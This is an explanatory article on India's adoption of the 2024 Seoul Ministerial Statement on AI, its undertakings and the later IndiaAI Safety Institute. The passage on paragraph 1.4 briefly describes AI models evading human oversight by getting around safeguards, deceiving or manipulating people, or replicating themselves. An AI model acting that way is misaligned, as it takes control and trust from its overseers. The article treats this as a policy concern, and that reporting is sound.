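# India and the Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI (May 2024)

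## How India came to sign: November 2023 to May 2024

On 22 May 2024, the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("the statement"). The non-binding text covers how governments should handle artificial intelligence, and its opening list of countries includes India. By joining, India said it planned, among other things, to help determine when the risks of the most advanced AI models become severe. At the time, it had no public body dedicated to testing such models.

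The statement has no signature block, so "adopted", the verb used in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, is more exact than "signed". Still, people often say that India "signed", and the UK, which hosted the summit jointly with South Korea, listed India among the "signatories" in a press release of the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. "Signed" is harmless as shorthand as long as readers don't take the statement for a treaty.

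### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The Seoul summit was the second in a series that began with the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. The summit's main product was a short joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). In it, 28 countries, including India and China, and the European Union agreed that advanced AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and that they would study the risks together.

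The Bletchley Declaration also defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It included certain narrow systems with similarly dangerous capabilities. Because the definition is relative, a system at the frontier in 2023 may not be there a year later. The governments worried that people might deliberately misuse such models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that the models might act in ways their makers did not intend and could not control.

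India sent Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then Minister of State for Electronics and IT (a junior ministerial rank), to Bletchley. He took part in two ministerial round tables, one on the risks of frontier AI and the other on sharing the opportunities, according to IndiaAI (2023), the Indian government's AI portal. He also met separately with counterparts from the UK, Australia, the Netherlands and Ireland. Abhishek Singh, who then ran the government's National e-Governance Division, also attended.

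Chandrasekhar's emphasis differed somewhat from that of the hosts. He told the summit that India looked at AI through a "prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability" (ThePrint, *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability*, 2023). By this he meant mainly safety for users and accountability for platforms, and he also discussed harm to users with the British AI minister. Singh similarly told a technology conference in Delhi that the government viewed AI regulation from the "point of user harm", and warned that without a global framework the technology might stay with a few companies and countries (ThePrint, *Global framework required to leverage the opportunities of AI*). This position is consistent with the Bletchley text, which covers bias, privacy and the digital divide as well as catastrophe, but it starts from harm to users rather than from whether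 a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

India also took the chair of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental group that then had 29 members, and hosted its summit in New Delhi in December 2023, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened. *After UK and India, AI global summit arrives in South Korea*, a preview of the Seoul meeting by the Indian news agency IANS, treated the New Delhi summit as part of the same series as Bletchley and Seoul, although it belonged to a separate process.

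The Bletchley and Seoul lists suggest that India was mostly continuing the process it had joined at Bletchley when it signed in May 2024. Of the 27 countries that adopted the Seoul statement, 25 had already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and the other two were Mexico and New Zealand. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the declaration but did not adopt the statement.

### Which countries had safety institutes

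Much of the Seoul diplomacy concerned AI safety institutes, a new kind of public or government-backed body that researches AI safety, tests models for risks or develops guidance for others who do. At the Bletchley summit, the UK presented its own institute as the world's first. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says the institute's purpose is to build the state's own ability to test AI for risks from bias and misinformation to loss of control. Companies at the summit said they would let the institute test frontier models before release.

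The United States announced an institute at the same time. By the end of the Seoul summit, Japan, South Korea and Canada had followed, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The European Union had suggested that its AI Office, set up under the EU's AI Act, would do the same job. Japan's prime minister dates the founding of its institute to February 2024 in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, so CSIS seems to be mistaken in listing Japan among the countries that had only announced one.

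India had neither opened nor announced an AI safety institute by May 2024. It announced one in January 2025.

### Indian AI policy in the spring of 2024

On 7 March 2024, eleven weeks before the Seoul meeting, India's Union Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year spending programme with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore (a crore is ten million), then roughly 1.25 billion US dollars. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for it.

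The Mission has seven pillars. Four appear in OpenGov Asia's *Shaping the Future India Advancing AI Excellence* (2024), a report on a government AI summit that July: computing capacity, foundational models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses), datasets and applications. The Free Press Journal's *IT Ministry Highlights Digital Infrastructure, AI & Governance Initiatives At IITF 2025* (2025) lists the other three: skills, startups and "Safe and Trusted AI". Most of this is industrial policy, meant to get Indian researchers and firms the chips, data and money they needed to build AI. But the Safe and Trusted AI pillar gave India, before Seoul, a budget line under which it could later set up a safety body.

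On 1 March 2024 MeitY sent online platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to users in India, and to label the output of such models as possibly wrong. Startups and investors objected that this amounted to a licensing system for AI. Chandrasekhar answered that the advisory was aimed at large platforms, not startups. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the need for permission but kept the labelling.

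The episode is useful context for what India did in May. For two weeks MeitY had asked for prior approval of models, a stronger control than anything in the Seoul texts. Approval depended on whether a model was reliable enough for the Indian public, which again reflected a concern with harm to users, and not on whether it was capable enough to be dangerous. Once the permission rule was gone, India had no AI-specific law and no procedure for examining a frontier model before release.

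### Two sessions and two lists

The Seoul summit produced three documents, and confusion about India's role usually comes from treating them as one. According to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration and its annex on 21 May, and ministers agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement on 22 May.

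President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak of the UK chaired the leaders' online meeting, which lasted an hour and 42 minutes. The Seoul Declaration, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) published in full, is in the name of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the European Union. The leaders call safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" in the declaration. They ask for national AI rules that can work together and support one another's efforts to create or expand safety institutes.

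The annex, also on the site of the Prime Minister of Canada (2024), covers the science in more detail. The same eleven parties say they want an international network to speed up research on AI safety. Possible steps include sharing information about what particular models can do, monitoring harms and incidents, and exchanging or jointly building evaluations, the tests institutes use to measure a model's abilities and risks. The annex is a non-binding statement of intent, but it identified the first members of a group of institutes that did not include India.

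Nothing indicates that India was invited to the leaders' session. On the eve of the summit, South Korea's presidential office named the invited countries, which Nam (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*, listed as the Group of Seven, Singapore and Australia. *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit*, from The Public's Radio, gives the same list. The attendance list from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes only the countries of the declaration, with Australia joining only the outcome document. This rules out CSIS's account that the session brought together the same governments as the first summit, which would include India.

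The Korean office did not explain in either report why it included some countries and not others, and there is no evidence that India asked to take part or declined an invitation. Seventeen of the 27 countries behind the statement, including India, Chile and the United Arab Emirates, had no part in the declaration. Anyone checking India's conduct against its Seoul commitments should therefore use the ministers' statement, not the leaders' declaration.

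The ministers met in person the next day, led by Lee Jong-Ho, South Korea's science minister, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the session had two parts, one on strengthening AI safety and one on sustainability and resilience, including energy use, jobs and misinformation. In the first part, governments were to present the work of their safety institutes. Japan's delegate did so, but India had no safety institute.

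The UK government reported that China attended in person and took part in the day's discussions on safety. But China is not among the statement's adopters, although it had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. The UK government did not explain this in its release.

The participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has 20 governments. Eight countries that adopted the statement are missing from it: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. A country could apparently adopt the statement without sending anyone to Seoul. The Indian government did take part, but the list includes no Indian company, university or civil society group.

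### Who acted for India

Neither the British list nor the Japanese account names the Indian delegate, but a briefing on relations with South Korea by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2024), dated 12 July 2024, does. It states that Abhishek Singh, Additional Secretary at MeitY, "participated in the AI Global Forum and the AI Seoul Summit Ministerial Meeting". The forum was a separate event that South Korea's foreign ministry ran on the same day. Foreign Minister Cho (2024), who hosted it, described it in *Opening Remarks* as taking place in parallel with the summit. A later version of the briefing, on the site of the Embassy of India, Seoul, omits Singh's name and has only "MeitY participated".

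An Additional Secretary is a senior career civil servant, one grade below the official who heads a ministry, so Singh was not one of "the Ministers" in whose name the statement begins. In its briefing, the ministry wrote that he represented India at the meeting, but not that he approved the text on India's behalf. The decision to join may well have come from Delhi beforehand.

The phrase "the Ministers" did not precisely describe some other countries' representatives either. Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister, who met a German state secretary, the rank just below minister, on the occasion. Singapore's prime minister joined the leaders online, while a senior minister of state went to Seoul, according to the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024). India's representation was modest compared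 with theirs and lower-ranking than at Bletchley, but this should not be given too much weight.

The general election is the obvious explanation for why no minister travelled to Seoul, but this is a guess, because neither the Ministry of External Affairs nor the embassy gives a reason. Indians voted in seven rounds between 19 April and 1 June 2024, and the Seoul meeting fell between the fifth and sixth. Ministers had gone to Seoul earlier that spring. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, was there on 5 and 6 March. On 18 March, two days after the Election Commission announced the polling dates, a minister of state attended a ministerial conference on AI and democracy, according to the Embassy of India, Seoul's *Visit of Hon'ble Minister of State for External Affairs and Education* (2024). Both trips came before voting began, so they don't show whether the election kept ministers away in May.

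Singh's other job, as chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, probably mattered more than his rank, because the Mission would have to pay for any Indian follow-up to the Seoul meeting he had attended. *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, a record of preparations for the next summit in Paris from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser to the Government of India, lists him in that post and as Additional Secretary at MeitY.

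## What the Seoul Ministerial Statement says

The statement has 19 numbered paragraphs in the copy that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published: a preamble (P1 and P2), sections on safety (1.1 to 1.6), innovation (2.1 to 2.4) and inclusivity (3.1 to 3.3), and a closing section on next steps (W1 to W4). In most of them the ministers set out beliefs and hopes, but seven undertakings are concrete enough that one can later check whether a government acted on them.

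| Undertaking | Paragraph | Main verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Establish frameworks for managing the risks of frontier AI | 1.2 | "recognize our role" |
| Promote credible external evaluations of frontier models | 1.2 | "recognize our increasing role" |
| Identify risk thresholds, with proposals hoped for before the Paris summit | 1.2, W3 | "acknowledge our role", "plan to collaborate" |
| Cooperate through safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", share evaluation datasets, and allow for language and culture in tests | 1.6 | "plan to share", "aim towards" |
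| Ease access to AI resources for startups, small firms and researchers | 2.3 | "are committed" |
| Promote AI education and skills | 3.2 | "are committed" |
| Support further evidence reports on AI risk | W2 | "resolve" |

The table leaves out promises that are too broad to test. In 2.2, for example, the governments intend to support the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance, and in 3.3 they commit to promoting advances in AI generally. Almost any government with a technology budget does both. The ministers also acknowledge their "different domestic capacities" in P2, which gives a country with few AI specialists a reason to do less than the UK or the US.

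### Frameworks, tests and thresholds

The frameworks in 1.2 are for managing the risks of frontier models that are commercially or publicly available. The ministers did not define "framework". A law would count, and voluntary guidelines presumably would too.

The governments recognized a role in promoting external evaluations, which are tests by someone other than the developer, for models that could pose severe risks. This does not commit them to running the tests themselves. A government could fulfill the role by encouraging a university or a private firm to test.

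A risk threshold is the level at which a model's risks would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". For example, a model that gives real help with making a nerve agent when testers switch off its safeguards has crossed the threshold, even if the released version reliably refuses such requests. The safeguards are then essential, but the ministers did not write that a developer must withhold such a model, or that anything else must follow.

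The companies that signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul went further. They promised to set thresholds beyond which risks would be "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Michelle Donelan said in the UK government's press release that companies would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work out where risks become severe.

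The ministers listed these factors for judging a model's risk: its capabilities, limitations and propensities (what it tends to do); its safeguards and how well they withstand attack; its foreseeable uses and misuses; the setting in which people deploy it; and its reach. Because setting and reach vary, the same model could be riskier in one country than in another.

The governments set their only deadline in W3. They planned to work on thresholds with companies, civil society and academia, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Meeting that deadline would have given them proposals to discuss but would not have put any thresholds into force.

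In paragraph 1.6, the governments planned to share good practice and evaluation datasets (the questions or tasks that testers give a model) and to work together on guidelines for safety tests. They would do this through safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". The second option was important for India, which had no safety institute, because it meant a ministry, a standards body or a university could do the work.

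The governments also wanted their testing to be interoperable, so that one country can use another's results, while recognizing that methods must allow for different languages and cultures. This safety paragraph has the most obvious practical use for India, because a model that refuses a harmful request in English may not refuse it in Tamil.

The statement does not define the "AI-related resources" in 2.3, but the term most naturally means computing power, data and models. The intended users include small firms, startups, universities and "even individuals". In 3.2 the governments promise training and digital literacy, and recognize a need for joint research and talent development with developing countries. W2 concerns the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in interim form shortly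 before the summit. The governments resolve to work together on future reports of this kind.

### The two severe risks

The ministers named two kinds of severe risk. One, described in paragraph 1.3, is that a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. This covers terrorists and criminals but not states' weapons programmes, for which the ministers pointed to existing law such as the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention.

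The word "meaningfully" is difficult to apply. A textbook or search engine already gives some help to someone who wants to make a poison, so testers have to decide how much more help a model must give before it counts as meaningful. The ministers did not specify this, but any useful threshold would have to.

The risk in 1.4 is that a model could evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, by manipulating or deceiving people, or through "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which it copies or changes itself without explicit human permission. The ministers wrote here of a model's "capability or propensity", but only of capability in 1.3. The difference makes sense because a model helps with a weapon when a person asks it to, so the main question is what it can do. But a model may deceive its operators without being asked, so testers also need to know its tendencies.

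The ministers acknowledged that the evidence was limited and called for more data on models with advanced agentic capabilities, which carry out long tasks on their own. They accepted that governments and developers had to prevent misuse and misalignment in the meantime.

Cyberattacks are not on the list, although the governments at Bletchley had singled out cybersecurity along with biotechnology. The ministers did not present the two risks as the only severe ones, so later work could have added cyberattacks. They also called in 1.1 for protection against "the full spectrum of AI risks", which could include the harms to ordinary users that Indian officials had emphasized.

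### Weaker verbs for safety

In the safety section the governments "recognize", "acknowledge", "encourage" and "plan to". "We are committed" appears only in 2.3, 3.2 and 3.3, under innovation and inclusivity. The strongest verb on safety is "resolve" in W2, where it applies to supporting reports about AI risk rather than controlling any model.

Official and press accounts credited India and the other countries with promises they did not make in the statement. The UK government announced that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers wrote only that they planned to collaborate and hoped to have proposals. The UK government also reported that countries had "committed to working with companies" on safeguards against loss of oversight. In paragraph 1.4, the ministers only "acknowledge the necessity" of preventing misuse and misalignment,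 including by working with companies. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* (2024) also described governments as committing to thresholds.

None of the governments explained the choice of verbs. Plausibly, a minister can safely promise training and computing power at home because the government controls the budget, whereas thresholds depend on science that was still immature and on the cooperation of companies that are mostly in other countries. The wording suited India because it was firmest on computing, data, startups and skills, which the IndiaAI Mission already covered.

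### Why the text is not binding

The words "We are committed" do not create a legal obligation. Whether a text binds states depends on what they intended, as Fife (2026) explained in *Non-legally binding international agreements* when presenting draft conclusions to the UN's International Law Commission. An express clause that a text is not binding normally settles the matter. Without one, lawyers look at all the elements together, case by case.

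The Seoul statement has no clause saying that it is non-binding. The declaration from the 2026 Delhi summit, by contrast, refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). But this omission does not make the Seoul statement a treaty. According to Fife, some members of the commission's drafting committee specifically warned against inferring that a text is a treaty because it lacks such a clause.

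The statement's wording clearly suggests that it is not binding. DFAT's *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, guidance from a signatory's foreign ministry, pairs treaty terms with non-binding counterparts in a table. "Shall" becomes "will", "obligations" become "commitments" and an "article" becomes a "paragraph". The table also lists joint statements as a non-binding form. Hill (2024), in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, gives many of the same pairs. Hill, a treaty lawyer and consultant to the British foreign ministry, advises drafters to express intentions rather than obligations.

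The Seoul ministers went further than this advice requires by using neither "shall" nor "will" for anything their governments were to do. The statement's wording is therefore weaker than that of an ordinary memorandum of understanding, in which participants typically write that they "will" do things. Its only formal feature is the heading "Preamble", which DFAT tells officials to avoid in non-binding texts, but the heading carries almost no weight when the text is read as a whole.

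The Seoul Ministerial Statement created no court, penalty or monitoring body. It did not require anyone to report on what they had done or to found a safety institute. India could have ignored all seven undertakings without breaking international law, though the weapons treaties named in 1.3 still bind their members.

Non-binding texts can still matter legally. As Fife noted, lawyers may use them as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have already joined. Someone could in principle cite 1.3 in an argument about how the chemical and biological weapons treaties apply to AI, but that would not amount to enforcing the statement against India.

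### An American model offered in India

People in India ordinarily buy access to frontier models trained abroad, for example by an American company in California. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) describes India as having a "deep reliance on the US or China" for the underlying technology.

The clause on frameworks in 1.2 applies to India here. It concerns the design, development, deployment and use of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models "in our respective jurisdictions". That last phrase could modify several of the words before it, but the company makes the model available in India and people use it there, so the result is the same on any sensible reading. India has recognized a role in managing the model's risks, even though no Indian built it.

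The next sentence, on external evaluations, covers models "developed in our jurisdictions" that could pose severe risks. This model was developed in the United States, so promoting an outside test falls to the American government, not to India. India may still test the model, but it has not said that it is responsible for doing so.

The Statement's sentence on thresholds has no geographical limit, so India acknowledged a role in determining when a frontier AI model's risks become severe, including for models developed abroad. Under paragraph 1.6, an Indian institution could also obtain test data from an American institute or help it write tests in Indian languages.

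If the company keeps the model for internal use, the frameworks clause no longer applies, because the model is not commercially or publicly available. The evaluations clause still applies, but for the United States. If an Indian company trains a model well short of the frontier, neither clause applies, because both are about frontier AI.

The statement therefore places more responsibility on India as a market than as a developer. The natural way to judge India's record on 1.2 is by whether it has a framework for powerful foreign models on sale to Indians. A programme to build Indian models, even a successful one, would not provide that framework.

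### Is a text like this worth having?

In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024), a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, argues that such texts are too weak. She describes the AI summits as "pageantry" that produces symbolic declarations instead of the enforceable rules that are needed. Without enforcement, companies can choose which guidelines to follow, and governments competing for technological advantage have little reason to hold back. Csernatoni accepts that voluntary commitments are useful early in the regulation of a new technology, but thinks summits should lead to binding agreements.

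Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in Computer Weekly that AI companies in a voluntary system can "simply decide to walk away", whereas drug companies must meet a regulator's standard because they need its approval before they can sell a medicine. Davies warned that if governments wait too long to give AI regulators similar powers, they may end up with rules that the industry has largely written. Davies acknowledged that the Seoul agreements helped to set a direction.

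The companies' record on their commitments gives the critics some support. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that by November 2025, eight of the twenty companies that had signed the commitments had not published the safety frameworks they promised. The other twelve had, though no treaty required it. Some of them might have published anyway, so the figure does not show how much the promise achieved.

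Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) give the main reply in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, arguing that regular summits keep participants accountable because a promise made at one meeting must be met by the next. In Seoul, for instance, governments got companies to commit to presenting their risk frameworks in Paris. They also note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from the summits. On this view, a non-binding text provides shared terms and expectations that others can later build into firmer rules.

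*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new international institutions, contains such an expectation. It treats defining risk thresholds, and agreeing how to respond to them, as a next step for states "as agreed in Seoul". The ministers had written nothing about agreed responses. People were already reading more into the statement than it contained. Non-binding texts can gain influence this way, though not very reliably.

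A more practical defence is that some governments will not sign anything stronger. The United States did not sign the Paris summit's statement in 2025. It endorsed the Delhi declaration a year later, although its representative said the country "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the United States may be open to cooperation if it is voluntary. If so, the realistic alternative to a text like Seoul's is often no joint text.

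The reply is convincing on definitions, because the statement gave its adopters a common description of two severe risks, which is useful to anyone writing tests. It is weaker on behaviour, because the best evidence that summit promises change behaviour concerns companies, which made more specific promises than the ministers did. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), an update by many of the same authors, itself concludes that informal structures and agendas set by each host limit the summits' long-term effect on policy.

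*India's AI ambition faces structural limits*, an Indian commentary on the Delhi declaration in The Tribune, suggests that a summit is better judged by whether it produced tools that can shape behaviour than by whether it produced a treaty. In the Seoul statement, the plan for risk thresholds in W3 was the most likely source of such a tool.

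## From the signing to the safety institute: June 2024 to February 2025

India announced a safety institute on 30 January 2025, eight months after the Seoul meeting. During those months there was a debate among policy analysts, a government consultation and a parliamentary question that the minister did not really answer.

### The case for an institute

Five weeks after the summit, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) argued in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* that India should have one. Both were at Carnegie India, the Delhi branch of an American think tank. They read India's part in the Seoul statement as a sign of "political appetite" for a national institute. They wrote that it could supply expertise for the safety tools that the IndiaAI Mission already planned to fund, and would keep India involved in international discussions, including those at the next summit in France. They expected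 companies to support it because public testing capacity could head off burdensome regulation and make it easier to work across markets.

The essay was a little generous in saying that the statement endorsed the idea of safety institutes, since paragraph 1.6 left governments free to use other bodies instead. Still, the essay shows that within weeks people in Delhi were using the statement to argue for an institute.

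By September, opinion on whether India should have an AI safety institute was divided, according to *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024). Chaudhuri, who directed Carnegie India, had talked to people in industry, government and civil society. Supporters thought an institute would bring in technical skills that the government lacked and stop rich countries from setting global norms alone. Sceptics asked whether it would become one more regulator in a field already crowded with ministries. Some also asked whether India was considering it only because "the West" wanted it to.

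Chaudhuri traced much of the scepticism to a belief that safety institutes are essentially rule-making bodies. This was wrong about the best-known one, the UK's. Mohanty and Bharadwaj had pointed out that it had tested five models without any regulatory powers, whereas the EU's AI Office could enforce the AI Act. An institute can examine powerful models without being able to ban them if it has skilled staff and companies give it access. The Indian debate nonetheless kept returning to powers and structure.

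Chaudhuri did not want India to copy any existing model, and thought the new body need not be called an institute. He imagined a physical site, perhaps at a leading technology university, with links to existing groups and laboratories where engineers from Kenya or Germany could work on farming, water and health. Regulation would stay with the ministries. The new body would have been at least as much a development programme as a testing body.

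### The consultation of October 2024

Abhishek Singh, who had represented India in Seoul, chaired MeitY's consultation on 7 October 2024. Officials told participants that the institute would help set standards, frameworks and guidelines but would not regulate, according to Odisha Bytes' *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), which relays a Hindustan Times report based on six people familiar with the matter.

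Before the meeting, MeitY sent questions to Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, to industry associations such as Nasscom, to several Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), and to consultancies and civil society groups. *BSA Provides Guidance on India AI Safety Institute* (Sanzgiri, 2024) gives much the same list. The questions were open-ended, and there is no sign that MeitY offered a choice of designs. It asked what the institute's objectives and structure should be, how it could develop safety tools suited to India, who its partners should be, and how it could win support.

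One of the replies, the Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute's Stakeholder Consultation* (2024), goes through the ministry's questions one by one. None of the questions concerns risk thresholds, chemical and biological weapons, or models that evade human control. India had planned in W3 to work on thresholds with companies, groups and universities like those consulted, but MeitY apparently did not ask them about thresholds, even though the deadline was four months away.

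The foundation, a Delhi non-profit that works with poor communities, wanted civil society to have at least 20% of the seats in the institute. It also wanted outsiders to be able to test Indian and foreign systems and report what they found. Its most demanding proposal would have required a safety committee with an outside member to clear every AI tool before deployment, which was close to the permission rule that MeitY had dropped in March 2024.

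Most other contributors wanted something much lighter. Sahiba (2024), in *India's AI Safety Institute*, argued for an advisory body with a hub-and-spoke design, in which a central office coordinates work at universities, startups, larger companies, civil society groups and government bodies. Sahiba worked at The Dialogue, a Delhi think tank that had received the ministry's questions.

The law firm Ikigai Law held its own round table of more than 20 people, including some from government and embassies. They discussed three structures for the institute: hub and spoke, a consortium whose members pool their expertise, and a decentralised model that builds on existing programmes. According to Ikigai Law's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025), several participants favoured a version of hub and spoke because it would bring in regional and sector expertise, for instance in farming and health care.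 The participants agreed that the institute should have no regulatory powers.

A hub-and-spoke model suits a country with good universities and little money for a new central laboratory, but it is less suited to frontier testing. A company that hesitates to show an unreleased model to one secure government team will probably hesitate more if the work is spread across many partner bodies. A small hub may also lack the staff to run difficult tests itself. Some participants in the round table saw shortages of skilled people, data and computing power as serious obstacles.

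S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, had a different emphasis from the Seoul text. Inc42's *Working On A Mechanism To Evaluate Safety Of AI* reported in late 2024 that he distinguished "safe and trusted AI" from the Western idea of "responsible AI", which governments are not expected to regulate. He wanted regulation to deal with harms such as misrepresentation and deepfakes. Indian officials had taken much the same position at Bletchley a year before.

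### The answer of 20 December 2024

Derek O'Brien, a member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, asked the government whether it saw the institute "as an advisor and not a regulator" and whether it had decided how to select the institute's members. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, answered all parts of the question in a single written reply (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024).

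Prasada answered neither question. He cited India's place in a Stanford ranking, described the pillars of the IndiaAI Mission and attached a list of 27 planned data laboratories. His only comments on the institute were that the government had consulted industry, academia, civil society and international bodies on its "framework, scope, and operational model", and that it was meant to be a key pillar of AI governance. He also reported that the Mission had selected eight projects under its Safe and Trusted AI pillar.

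The reply does not say whether the institute would regulate, which is odd because officials had reportedly told companies in October that it would not. That decision may not have been final. More likely, the ministry reused a standard text about the Mission, since Prasada's reply to a different question seven weeks later repeats long passages of the earlier reply word for word.

### The announcement of 30 January 2025

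Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister for electronics and IT, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at a media event in Delhi that was mainly about 18,693 graphics processors for Indian researchers and firms and plans for an Indian AI model. The official press release, the Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), is largely about those subjects and covers the institute in one sentence near the top and a short section further down.

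Under that section's design, the IndiaAI Mission would "incubate" the institute, which presumably meant housing and funding it at first. Universities, research bodies and private companies would join the hub and take up projects under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. The research would use Indian datasets and reflect India's "social, economic, cultural, and linguistic diversity".

Vaishnaw also promised a "techno-legal approach". The release does not define the phrase, but it had been used in India before. Chaudhuri uses it to describe how India built its public digital systems, with engineers writing protections such as privacy into the software instead of leaving them to regulation.

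The eight projects were the institute's first visible content, although the Mission had chosen them before the institute existed.

| Theme | Institutions | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Unlearning in generative foundation models |
| Synthetic data | IIT Roorkee | Artificial data and methods for reducing bias |
| Bias mitigation | National Institute of Technology Raipur | Reducing bias in health care systems |
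| Explainable AI | Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, Mindgraph Technology | Explainable and privacy-preserving AI for security |
| Privacy | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Robust privacy-preserving models |
| Ethical certification | IIIT Delhi, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Nishpaksh, a tool for assessing fairness |
| Algorithm auditing | Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, an open-source auditing toolkit |
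| Governance testing | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Track-LLM, for transparency and risk assessment of language models |

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. A developer might use it to delete someone's personal records. In principle it could also remove knowledge that helps people make weapons, a use directly relevant to the risk in paragraph 1.3 of the statement. But the press release describes the eight projects as work on data privacy and ethical auditing.

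ParakhAI is for "participatory" auditing, which normally means that the people an algorithm affects help examine it. Such an audit might reveal that a welfare system wrongly rejects applicants from one region, but it is much less likely to reveal whether a model can deceive its operators. Track-LLM comes closest to what the ministers discussed in Seoul, because it deals with the risks of large language models in general. None of the eight titles mentions weapons, deception or loss of human control.

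The Mission had also opened a second call for projects on five themes: watermarking and labelling, ethical frameworks, risk assessment and management, stress-testing tools, and deepfake detection. Two of the five concern synthetic content, which was also Krishnan's concern. The risk assessment and stress-testing themes could cover severe risks if an applicant proposed it.

### What the announcement left out

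The Press Information Bureau does not give the institute's budget, staff numbers or director. It does not say whether the institute would be a separate legal body or a programme within the ministry. It also does not mention any arrangement with AI companies for testing frontier models, before or after release. The UK's institute had companies' promises of access for such testing from the start.

A week later, in a written answer of 7 February, Prasada broke down the Mission's ₹10,371.92 crore by component (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities*, 2025). The whole Safe and Trusted AI pillar received ₹20.46 crore over five years, or about 2.5 million US dollars, which is 0.2% of the total and a fifth of what the Mission set aside for overheads and contingencies. The UK had started its institute with £100 million, roughly ₹1,100 crore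 by Odisha Bytes' conversion, which is more than fifty times as much. The ₹20.46 crore had to cover all the pillar's projects as well as anything India's institute might need.

Prasada described the pillar and listed the eight projects again in this answer, but did not mention the institute that Vaishnaw had announced eight days earlier. At that point the institute seems to have been more a new name for work already under way than an organisation. IndiaAI did not invite partner institutions to join it until May 2025.

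At the January event, Vaishnaw said that Indian servers could host the open-source model of the Chinese company DeepSeek after security checks. Checking a powerful foreign model before Indians use it seems like work for a safety institute, but the release does not assign the checks to the institute or explain what they would cover.

### Did Seoul lead to the institute?

The official texts do not connect the safety institute to the Seoul statement. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), an article published the day after the announcement, places the institute under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar and does not mention the statement. The press release and the parliamentary answers of December and February do not mention it either. In its May 2025 call for partners, IndiaAI again attributes the institute to that pillar. Another government document may make the connection, but these five are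 the most likely places to find it.

The timing also leaves it unclear whether the statement led to the institute. The institute came after Seoul, but eleven weeks before the summit, the Cabinet had already approved the pillar that funded it. Several other countries had founded institutes before India did, so it had examples to follow whether or not it had signed the statement.

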